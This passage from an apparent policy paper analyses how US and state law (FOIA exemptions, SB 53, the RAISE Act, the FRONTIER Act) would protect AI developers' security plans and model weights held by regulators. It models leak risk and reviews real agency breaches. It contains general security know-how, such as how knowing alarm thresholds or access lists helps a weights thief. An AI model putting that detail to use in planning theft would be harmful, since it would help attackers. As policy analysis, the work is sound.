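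*Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) relaxed the 1974 test for information that companies provide voluntarily. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute that wrote candid reports on safety problems at their plants. The institute gave copies to the NRC on condition that the agency not release them without its consent. Critical Mass, a campaign group, asked for the reports, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it by seven votes to four. The court held that information provided voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily release it to the public. The stricter 1974 test still applied to information that the government required.

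That would have been a problem for Larkfield, because a licensee can't choose whether to file its plan. The Supreme Court mostly resolved it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop received in food stamps every year. The trial court ordered the release because it found that the figures might do shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. The department accepted the ruling, so a grocers' trade association appealed. The Supreme Court rejected the substantial-harm test by six votes to three because nothing in FOIA's text required it. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the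 assurance is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would still have required the agency to show genuine harm.

Larkfield's plan should pass this test, as long as the company actually keeps it private. The regulator should promise confidentiality in writing when it asks for the plan. Larkfield should have confidentiality agreements with its auditors and data-centre suppliers, and showing the network diagrams to prospective customers would weaken its claim.

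In a more recent case, *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), a passengers' group sought the documents behind the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after two crashes. The appeals court in Washington let the agency withhold Boeing's technical submissions, although officials had publicly promised transparency. The agency could also withhold its own comments where they would reveal what Boeing had told it.

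That ruling would help the regulator protect an inspector's comment that repeats Larkfield's description of the maintenance connection. Exemption 4 less clearly covers a weakness that the regulator's own testers discover, because the regulator might have generated that information rather than obtained it from Larkfield.

### Exemptions for classified, internal and law-enforcement records

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which probably wouldn't include a plan that Larkfield's own staff wrote. The regulator could classify its testers' findings, and a senior official could approve this even after the reporter's request arrived. But then the regulator couldn't show the findings to the uncleared engineers who have to fix the problem.

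Exemption 5 covers letters and memos within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit couldn't normally obtain. It often protects the advice that officials give before a decision. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover papers that Native American tribes had sent the department to support their own claims to water. Larkfield would also be writing in its own interest, so Exemption 5 could protect the regulator's internal debate about the plan but not the plan itself.

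For about thirty years, agencies also withheld security documents under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner had asked for data and maps showing how far an explosion at a naval weapons depot would reach, and the Navy refused because the information could help an attacker. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that Exemption 2 covers only matters such as hiring, discipline and pay. It recognised that the Navy might have good reasons for secrecy, but suggested that it use classification or Exemption 7, or ask Congress for a new law. That December, Congress let the defence secretary withhold details of weaknesses in military infrastructure unless the public interest in releasing them outweighs the danger.

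Exemption 7 applies to records compiled for law enforcement, which includes enforcement by regulators. Exemption 7(E) protects investigators' techniques and guidelines that would help people evade the law if released. Exemption 7(F) protects information whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. In a 2014 case about dams on the Rio Grande, the appeals court in Washington treated preventing attacks as law enforcement. It let a federal agency withhold emergency plans under 7(E) and flood maps under 7(F).

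An AI regulator could probably use 7(E) to withhold its inspection handbook, because companies could use the handbook to prepare for a visit without improving their security. The exemption is a poor fit for Larkfield's alarm rules, which are the company's methods, not the government's. A court might also decide that the regulator had collected the plan for licensing rather than law enforcement. Under 7(F), the regulator would have to persuade a judge that someone could use the plan to steal the weights and then use the model to hurt people. That link to physical danger is much less direct than the one for a map of the houses below a dam.

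### Foreseeable harm and lawsuits

Since 2016, an agency that withholds information under an exemption must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits release. The appeals court in Washington expects a concrete explanation of that harm rather than a general warning. The regulator could easily explain the harm from releasing page 140 while the connection is open, but not the harm from releasing the plan's introduction, which reveals nothing specific.

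Trial judges have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. In 2019 one required an agency to show genuine harm to the company's business, while another held that losing confidentiality was enough harm. The dispute may make little difference to Larkfield, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to release most information covered by Exemption 4 without legal authority.

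Executive Order 12600 (1987) lets Larkfield mark the passages it considers confidential when it files the plan. If the regulator is considering releasing any of them, it must normally notify Larkfield and give the company time to object. If the regulator rejects the objections, it must explain why and notify Larkfield before releasing the passages.

Larkfield could then sue to stop the release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to block the release of information about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to, so Chrysler couldn't sue under FOIA. A company can instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful agency decisions, and argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The judge then usually reviews the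 agency's reasons with some deference, whereas when a requester sues, the judge decides the matter afresh.

This procedure may not warn every company that a release could harm. Reagan's order gives notice to the company that submitted the information, so the supplier that runs Larkfield's data centre might not hear that the regulator was about to release a page about its building. Larkfield might also decide not to object, so under Exemption 4, secrecy that matters to national security would depend partly on how hard a private company chose to fight for it.

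### What a withholding statute must contain

A regulator could probably keep a security plan secret without a withholding statute, but at considerable risk. It might have to rely on one exemption for Larkfield's description of the connection and another for its own testers' description of it. In each lawsuit it would have to describe in public what it was withholding and why. A mistake would also be hard to correct, since nobody can recall a security plan once it is online. The NRC avoids much of this difficulty because section 147 lets it withhold Safeguards Information under Exemption 3.

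Exemption 3 covers information that another statute exempts from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion over whether to withhold the information, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of material to be withheld. If Congress passed it after 28 October 2009, it must also cite the paragraph containing Exemption 3, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3). This requirement makes it harder for a new exemption in a long bill to go unnoticed.

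Courts disagree about whether a statute still permits withholding if Congress leaves out the citation to Exemption 3. Congress has repeatedly restricted the release of data about guns that police have traced, and the 2012 version of the restriction didn't include the citation. In 2020 one federal appeals court refused to treat that version as a basis for withholding under Exemption 3. Another gave effect to it, reasoning that an earlier Congress can't dictate how a later one must write its laws.

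The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed in June, avoids this problem. It would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate in good faith on certain security risks. Companies that wanted to jointly delay a model would first have to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. The notice would be "withheld, without discretion, from the public under section 552(b)(3)", and the government could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies. The same protection would cover any information derived from the notice that would reveal its substance.

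Latta's wording meets both requirements of Exemption 3, but it covers too much. It would hide even the fact that two competitors had agreed to hold back a product, which their customers might reasonably want to know, and the secrecy would never expire. The draft AI category, which already has a harm test and a two-year limit, needs only a narrower clause:

> (g) The regulator shall withhold information from the public under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, if the information meets the test in (a). State and local public-records laws do not apply to copies of that information that the regulator shares with state or local bodies. The regulator shall release every part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected information.

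If the reporter sued over page 140, a judge could still ask whether releasing it would significantly increase the likelihood of theft. Under Latta's wording, the judge would mainly have to decide whether the document was a notice.

### Disclosure rules in California and New York

The main AI laws in California and New York require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe how they protect unreleased model weights. The laws also require reports to the state, and exempt many of those reports from public-records requests. Neither law requires a company to file anything as detailed as Larkfield's plan.

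The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state. California's public-records law doesn't apply to reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, or reports from employees who raise concerns under the Act. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on access, so the Act includes a finding that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

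The state's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the security risks first.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same redaction rule. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and risk summaries. The office may share them with other government bodies, and they will remain exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law if it does.

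An earlier New York State Senate version of the Act would have let state officials read a developer's safety and security protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The final Act dropped that right but lets the new office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The Act's exemption from freedom-of-information law doesn't mention frameworks, so if the office obtained Larkfield's unredacted framework, it would have to rely on the state's ordinary exemptions to withhold it. One of these protects the computer security of organisations that share information with an agency.

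In both states, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither requires a report of theft alone. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkfield's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, there might be no incident report for the reporter to request.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the federal government much more information. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year. The biggest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive the reports. Developers would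 have to report incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of weights, even if it injured no one.

A developer could redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety or national security. It would have to explain each redaction and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit report. One provision gives the under secretary access only to a redacted version, but the general rule on redactions seems to require the developer to send the full text.

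The redaction rules are stricter for the independent assessments. Developers could redact them only as far as reasonably necessary. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, and the under secretary would have 30 days to decide whether it was justified. A reporter couldn't ask for a review, and the bill has no similar procedure for frameworks.

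The under secretary would have to limit access to incident and risk reports to people with a specific need to know, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive those reports and the independent assessments. The bill appears to contradict itself on whether the assessments would be redacted, because one provision sends participating states a redacted copy, while another lets them receive the reports without mentioning redaction. Each state that opted in would give foreign intelligence services another office to target.

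The bill's FOIA exemption covers only the independent assessments, summaries and supporting materials that go to the under secretary. It has two serious gaps:

- **It leaves out many sensitive documents.** Incident reports, risk summaries and unredacted frameworks have no exemption of their own. If Larkfield were too small to need an independent assessment, the exemption wouldn't cover anything it filed.
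- **It lacks the right citation.** The bill exempts the assessments from "section 552", which is FOIA as a whole, and doesn't cite section 552(b)(3). A court might accept this as a clear enough statement of what Congress wanted, but the dispute over gun data shows that it might not.

The exemption also wouldn't override state public-records laws. By contrast, when the federal government shares Protected Critical Infrastructure Information with a state, federal law bars the state from releasing it under its own records law. Adding similar protection and the missing citation would take a few lines.

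The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a September entry in a legislative tracker, shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pushing for a committee vote that month, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

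| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must a company report a theft of weights? | Only if it results in death or injury | Only if it results in death or injury | Yes |
| Does the government receive the unredacted framework? | No | Not automatically | Yes |
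| What is exempt from public requests? | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use risk assessments | Independent assessments, their summaries and supporting materials |

### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places a general duty of confidentiality on the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The duty covers what developers of the most capable general-purpose models tell the Commission about their security. EU citizens and residents can still ask for Commission documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security.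 If disclosure would harm only a company's commercial interests, the Commission must release the document when there is an overriding public interest in doing so. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such balancing test, so a reporter might sometimes learn more about a company's broken promises from the Commission than from a US agency.

### The case against blanket exemptions

A blanket exemption covers everything a company files, including material that would not help a thief. Critics object that it also hides the regulator's mistakes and the company's broken promises. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for Navy reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the leak could have started a chain reaction and killed a worker. But the NRC had been withholding almost all documents about the plant on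 security grounds since 2004, so residents learned of the leak more than a year later, after the NRC mentioned it in a report to Congress. The NRC then reviewed the documents and released many of them. Most of that secrecy came from agency policy rather than a statute. A blanket exemption written into law could have the same effect and would be harder to reverse.

Supporters reply that reviewing documents line by line is risky when a foreign intelligence service may read what is released. A FOIA officer with a 20-day deadline may not recognise that a harmless-looking job title identifies someone with access to the weights. An attacker can also combine small releases about several companies that share a supplier. Although a licensee can't refuse to file a plan, it can write a vague one if it expects the public to read it.

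These are good reasons for a firm rule about network diagrams, alarm rules and open weaknesses, but much weaker reasons for hiding the date of an inspection, the number of overdue repairs or the size of a fine. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for assessments is too broad in this respect. The bill requires developers to publish redacted versions, but the developer chooses the redactions and only officials can challenge them. Under ordinary FOIA rules, a reporter could ask a judge to check whether a blacked-out paragraph contained secret or merely embarrassing information. It would be better to exempt specific information, as the draft category does, and require the regulator to publish basic facts about each licensee's compliance.

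### A request for five documents

Suppose the maintenance connection is still open, Larkfield has missed its deadline for closing it, and the regulator has fined the company. The reporter asks the regulator for five documents. Without a withholding statute, the probable results would be:

| Document | Probable result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's security plan | Mostly withheld; introduction and other general passages released | Exemption 4 |
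| The inspection report on the connection | Heavily redacted | Exemption 4 for what Larkfield told the inspectors; possibly 7(E) or 7(F) for the rest |
| A staff memo advising the regulator not to approve the plan | Mostly withheld | Exemption 5 |
| The NSA's Top Secret report on the fake conference invitations | Withheld | Exemption 1 |
| The order fining Larkfield | Released with technical details redacted | FOIA requires agencies to publish final orders in individual cases |

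The outcome of a request for the inspection report is the hardest to predict. If the inspectors discovered for themselves that the connection bypasses an alarm, Exemption 4 might not cover that finding, and the regulator would have to argue that releasing it would reveal an enforcement technique or endanger someone. Paragraph (g) would make the most difference here, because it would protect the finding regardless of who made it. The regulator should still release the date of the inspection and the fact that Larkfield failed it.

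The regulator would consult the NSA about the Top Secret report. If even the report's existence were classified, the regulator could refuse to confirm or deny that it had a copy. The reporter might have more success requesting the unclassified tearline, although the web addresses in it could still be sensitive if the hackers were using them.

The staff memo may be what the reporter wants most, because it would show that the regulator approved Larkfield's plan against its own experts' advice. Paragraph (g) wouldn't protect that advice, but Exemption 5 probably would, as long as the regulator could explain how releasing it would discourage staff from being frank. The reporter could get some of the facts in the memo if the regulator could separate them from the advice. If the regulator had followed the advice and adopted the memo as the explanation for its decision, it couldn't withhold the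 memo as internal advice.

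## How a regulator can leak its licensees' secrets

A foreign intelligence service could get Larkfield's security plan by stealing the regulator's copy. The regulator would probably keep that copy with the plans of every other licensee, so a thief who got in could take them all. Banks already worry about this with their own regulators. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), four financial trade associations told the Treasury that federal agencies attract hackers because their systems are "concentrated repositories of sensitive information on multiple regulated entities".

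Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The regulator holds every licensee's security plan.
2. A security plan helps an attacker steal model weights.
3. Someone can break into the regulator.
4. One break-in exposes all the plans.

If all four are true, a licence meant to prevent theft also creates a single place where a thief could weaken the whole industry's defences.

The first premise is true of SAFE-AI, where the whole plan goes to the institute, but Congress could design a licence that left the plans with the companies. The second premise is true of most of Larkfield's plan, at least against thieves weaker than a major state. Breaches at real agencies support the third premise much more strongly than the fourth.

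### A calculation for five companies

Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of leaking their security plan in any year, and nobody else has a copy. On average, 0.25 plans leak each year, or one every four years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five leak in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

If a regulator that also has a 5% chance of a breach holds copies of all five plans, Larkfield's plan stays secret only when neither Larkfield nor the regulator is breached, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Larkfield's yearly risk nearly doubles, to 9.75%, and the expected number of leaked plans rises to about 0.49. The chance that all five leak is now about 5%, because a single breach of the regulator would leak them all.

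If each of n companies has a yearly risk c and the regulator has a risk r, the general formulas are:

- expected number of plans exposed = n × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)]
- chance that all are exposed = r + (1 − r) × cⁿ

With five companies at 5% each, different values for the regulator give these results:

| Regulator's yearly risk | Expected plans exposed | Chance that at least one leaks | Chance that all five leak |
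|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.250 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 0.1% | 0.255 | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.298 | 23.4% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.488 | 26.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.725 | 30.4% | 10% |

The regulator barely changes the chance that some plan leaks in a given year, but it greatly raises the chance of the worst outcome, the loss of all five. Even a regulator fifty times as secure as the companies, with a 0.1% chance of a leak, makes that loss about 3,000 times as likely.

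That ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the companies' risks are independent, which they probably aren't. AI developers buy software from the same suppliers and rent space from the same data-centre firms. If a shared flaw had a 1% chance each year of exposing all five plans, a regulator with a 5% chance of leaking them would raise the risk of losing them all from about 1% to about 6%. That sixfold increase is still serious, but it is far smaller than the 160,000-fold increase calculated by assuming independence.

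The calculation also leaves out the regulator's purpose, which is to prevent theft of weights. If a leaked plan doubles the chance that a thief gets Larkfield's weights, then a regulator's copy with a 5% risk of leaking raises Larkfield's chance of losing them by about a twentieth, for example from 2% to 2.09%. Inspections would make up for that if they cut the chance of theft by just over 4%. If a leaked plan made theft ten times as likely, inspections would have to cut it by about 23%. The case for collecting plans depends on how much a plan helps a thief and how much inspections help a company, and nobody has measured either.

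Averages may understate the harm from losing all the plans together, because a thief with five plans can compare them and choose the weakest company to attack. But a thief who has already stolen the best model gains less from stealing the second best.

### What happened when hackers reached agencies

The closest precedent is an intrusion at CISA, the agency that might test AI companies' defences under SAFE-AI. High-risk chemical plants filed their security plans through an online tool that CISA ran. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, those plans could include the types of fences, locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls at each plant. The plants also filed assessments of their own weaknesses, which could show where security features were.

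An intruder got into the tool's remote-access device, made by Ivanti, between 23 and 26 January 2024. CISA (2024) told the plants the intruder had installed a web shell, a program that lets someone send commands to a machine over the internet, and had used it several times over two days. CISA's investigators found no evidence that the intruder had got past the device or copied any data. The agency had encrypted the files, and the intruder didn't have access to the keys. The incident was therefore a possible exposure. It suggests that the fourth premise can fail, because an attacker can break into a system that holds every plan and still be unable to read any of them.

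Other details are less reassuring. The plants' submissions went back to June 2007, and CISA still had them in the tool six months after the chemical programme's legal authority ran out. Four days before the intrusion, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti product. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA's letter to the plants is dated 20 June, five months after the intrusion and about three months after a news site broke the story. Larkfield would have wanted to know sooner than that if someone had read page 140 in January.

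#### The bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a worse breach because hackers certainly read what the banks had sent it. Microsoft warned the agency on 11 February 2025 about unusual activity between an administrator account and staff mailboxes, and the OCC shut the account down the next day. By then the hackers had probably had access to about 148,000 emails, starting around May 2023, according to SIFMA's letter.

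On 26 February the OCC (2025) said it saw no sign of an effect on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Six days later, the OCC confirmed in a letter to bank chief executives that the intruder had accessed information the banks had provided for supervision. The agency needed time to read the emails, but it requires banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours.

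It is less clear whether the hackers got anything like a security plan. The emails may have included details of banks' cybersecurity and assessments of their weaknesses, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. The hackers read mailboxes, and the OCC's investigators found no sign that they had moved into its other systems. An AI regulator could therefore secure its archive of security plans and still have part of one stolen because an inspector had attached it to an email.

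JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reacted by sharing less with the regulator electronically, according to PYMNTS, although examiners working on site could still see the banks' records. Citigroup, which was under a stricter OCC order at the time, reportedly did not cut back. In its letter, SIFMA complained that some examiners kept asking banks to submit sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating the breach. The trade associations also used the letter to ask for fewer and simpler examinations, so security was not their only concern. But the episode shows a harm that the calculation leaves out. After a breach, a regulator may know less about its companies just when they most need checking. A licensee that depends on the regulator's approval, however, may not feel free to withhold anything.

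The three main banking regulators have since issued guidance that relies more on access that the bank controls, as SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* describes.

#### Stolen earnings at the SEC

The clearest case of theft followed by harm is from 2016. Companies file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR, and can submit test files first to check that a filing will work. Some companies put real, unpublished earnings in their test files. The SEC (2019) accused Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian hacker, of bypassing EDGAR's login controls and passing such files to traders. The traders allegedly used them to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, making at least $4.1 million.

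The SEC found and patched the flaw that October. The following year, Ieremenko tried to get back in by posing as a member of the agency's security staff, according to Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019). The finance magazine CFO reported that the chairman did not disclose the breach until September 2017. According to the SEC, a court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko in July 2021 because he had not contested the case.

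Ieremenko's choice of targets supports the concentration argument. The SEC had already accused him of hacking newswire services, which distribute many companies' announcements. He seems to have targeted places that hold many companies' secrets, as a regulator does. The case also shows that an agency can lose information it never needed, since EDGAR could have processed a test file with invented numbers.

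#### The breaches of November 2026

In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of a system for analysing public information (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). The breach also affected the agency that analyses satellite imagery, but the hackers reached no classified material, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the same month, news broke of a hack of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that federal, state and local police share. President Trump appeared to confirm the hack in an interview.

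*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for several of these breaches, using an AI tool called Artex. Artex automates attacks and typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't yet patched. One security executive said that attacking this quickly sacrifices stealth and depth. Artex would therefore be more dangerous to a regulator that patches slowly than to one that keeps its most sensitive files on a separate network.

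| Breach | Way in | What is known or officially alleged | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA chemical tool, January 2024 | Ivanti remote-access device | The intruder controlled the device | Whether anyone read a security plan; CISA found no evidence of theft |
| OCC email, about May 2023 to February 2025 | Account with administrator privileges | The intruder accessed banks' supervisory information | How much of it described weaknesses in banks' security |
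| SEC filing system, 2016 | Bypassed login controls | The hacker took unpublished earnings, and traders used them | Whether anyone else used the files |
| US spy agencies, disclosed November 2026 | Reportedly the Artex tool | Hackers breached an unclassified system | What they took |
| FBI crime database, disclosed November 2026 | Probably the Artex tool | Hackers breached the database, as the president appeared to confirm | What they took |

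These cases show that people can break into agencies, including some with considerable security expertise. They aren't enough to estimate the yearly risk needed for the calculation, because agencies that kept their secrets don't make the news and some breaches go undetected. They also support the fourth premise less than they first appear to, because the government has not confirmed in any of them that an intruder took a complete set of security plans.

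### Employees, contractors and former staff

A regulator can also lose a plan through someone who is allowed to read it. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau disclosed that an employee had emailed confidential records about dozens of companies and personal details of about 256,000 consumers to a personal account. According to SIFMA's letter, the bureau's inspector general found two years later that the bureau still didn't properly limit which staff could see confidential supervisory information. The bureau also had no set process for telling companies when it lost their information.

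Need-to-know rules usually cover inspectors, but the people who run the regulator's computers may have wider access than any inspector. A contractor managed the OCC's email system, and the agency tightened its supervision of that work after the breach. In December 2024, hackers used a key stolen from a software supplier to reach some Treasury workstations. The Treasury described the hackers as sponsored by the Chinese state. An AI regulator that vets every official who opens Larkfield's plan could still overlook the contractor who backs up the server.

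Former staff are a different problem, because the regulator can't take back what they remember. An inspector who had read five companies' plans would be valuable to any of them, and each could pay her more than the government does. In 2014 a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York joined Goldman Sachs, where he obtained confidential supervisory documents about another bank from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to stealing government property, and Goldman paid regulators more than $86 million in penalties.

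Charles Eccleston, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had dismissed in 2010, later offered to sell a foreign embassy the email addresses of US energy officials. While dealing with FBI agents who posed as foreign agents, he emailed dozens of Energy Department employees what he thought was a link to hostile software. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2016. His case suggests that a former employee's knowledge of how an agency works can help an attacker even if the employee took no documents.

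The Trade Secrets Act is worded for serving federal officers and employees, so it might not cover an inspector who has left. Paragraph (b) of the draft AI category would, because it binds former staff. But that duty is hard to enforce when the information is in someone's memory. If Larkfield's competitor hires the inspector and she tells it to close its old maintenance connections, she may be using what she remembers from page 140 or just giving sensible advice. A ban on working for any licensee for a few years would make such cases rarer, but it would also make the regulator's jobs less attractive to the people it most needs.

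### Copies for Congress, courts and states

Other institutions have good reasons to see parts of the plans, but each copy gives a thief another place to look. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, which covers sharing between AI companies and government laboratories, argues that hackers will target the partner with the weakest security and that a breach there can spread. The essay doesn't measure the risk, but the earlier calculation can show how it would grow. If the regulator and three other bodies each held all five plans and each had a 5% yearly risk, the chance of losing all five plans in a given year would be about 19%.

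#### Congress

A congressional committee can't oversee the regulator properly if it sees only what the regulator chooses to show it. But once the committee has page 140, the regulator has little control over the page. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection to read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Careless storage is probably a bigger danger than deliberate disclosure. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, confirmed in November 2025 that hackers had breached its systems.

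#### Courts

If Larkfield challenged a fine for leaving the maintenance connection open, the regulator would have to prove that the connection existed, and page 140 would be its best evidence. A judge can seal the page, which keeps it from the public but not necessarily from hackers. In January 2021 the federal courts suspected that hackers had reached sealed filings in their electronic system, and began requiring lawyers to file the most sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device. In August 2025 the judiciary acknowledged further attacks on that system. Filing page 140 on paper would work well, since only the judge and a few lawyers would need to read it.

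#### States

State attorneys general who opted to receive the FRONTIER Act's reports would also hold copies, and their offices' security budgets vary widely. Nobody has publicly shown that the hackers who breached the FBI's crime database got in through a state or local police force, so that breach isn't clear evidence that sharing with states is risky.

### Would the plans be safer with the companies?

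AI companies get hacked too. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders hadn't reached its model weights, source code or customer conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. A company might well keep its security plan in its business systems, so the intrusion is more relevant to security plans than to model weights.

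Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to *The Jerusalem Post*. The third level is roughly enough to keep out organised criminals but not a leading state's best hackers.

These facts weaken the concentration argument but don't refute it. If each company had a 20% chance of losing its own plan, a regulator with a 5% risk would raise the expected number of leaks from 1 to 1.2, a much smaller proportional increase than when the companies' risk was 5%. But Larkfield would still keep its own copy, so giving another to a careful agency wouldn't reduce the risk of a leak from Larkfield itself.

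Some agencies guard secrets better than most companies. The November 2026 breach of the spy agencies reached only a system for public information. An AI regulator could keep plans on a classified network even though the plans themselves aren't classified, but its inspectors would find that inconvenient, and people tend to email copies when a system is inconvenient. How well the regulator guards secrets matters a great deal. If its yearly risk is 1%, the companies need to cut their own risk of losing a plan only from 5% to about 4% to keep the expected number of leaks the same. If the regulator's risk is also 5%, the expected number can't fall below 0.25, however much the companies improve.

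Another reply is that good security should survive disclosure of its design, as Kerckhoffs said of ciphers. An inspector could use this as a test. If Larkfield worries most about someone reading its network diagram, it probably relies too much on keeping the diagram secret, and the regulator should make the company fix that. The reply works less well for alarm rules. An alarm that goes off when someone copies more than a set amount of data is much easier to avoid if the thief knows the amount, and any rule that allows normal work will leave some gap like this. The list of jobs with access would also help a thief, and Larkfield can't remove that weakness because it will always need some people who can reach the weights.

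### Senator Warner's bill and the weights themselves

A regulator could hold model weights, which are more dangerous than plans. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5061, a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that access would include the model's weights and the configuration files and software needed to run it. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes the aim as a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models.

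Under the bill, the NSA would offer security guidance that developers could ignore, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains. The bill would not create a licence, because a developer wouldn't need the agency's approval to release its model. But a developer that still withheld access after a seven-day chance to comply could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without that guidance. President Trump's June executive order instead lets developers volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. The Senate has referred the bill to its commerce committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. King & Spalding, a law firm, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

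A regulator has good reason to want a model's weights. With them, testers can strip out the model's safeguards and retrain it, as a thief would, and see what it can then do. Testers who can only send the model questions learn less about what it could do if stolen.

Leaking the weights would also do a different kind of harm from leaking a plan. A thief who has Larkfield's plan still has to break in, and Larkfield can close the maintenance connection, change its alarms and move people to other jobs. A thief who has the weights already has the model, and Larkfield can't change the copy or get it back. The calculation for plans could allow for a leak that leads to nothing, but a leak of the weights is itself the loss that the system exists to prevent.

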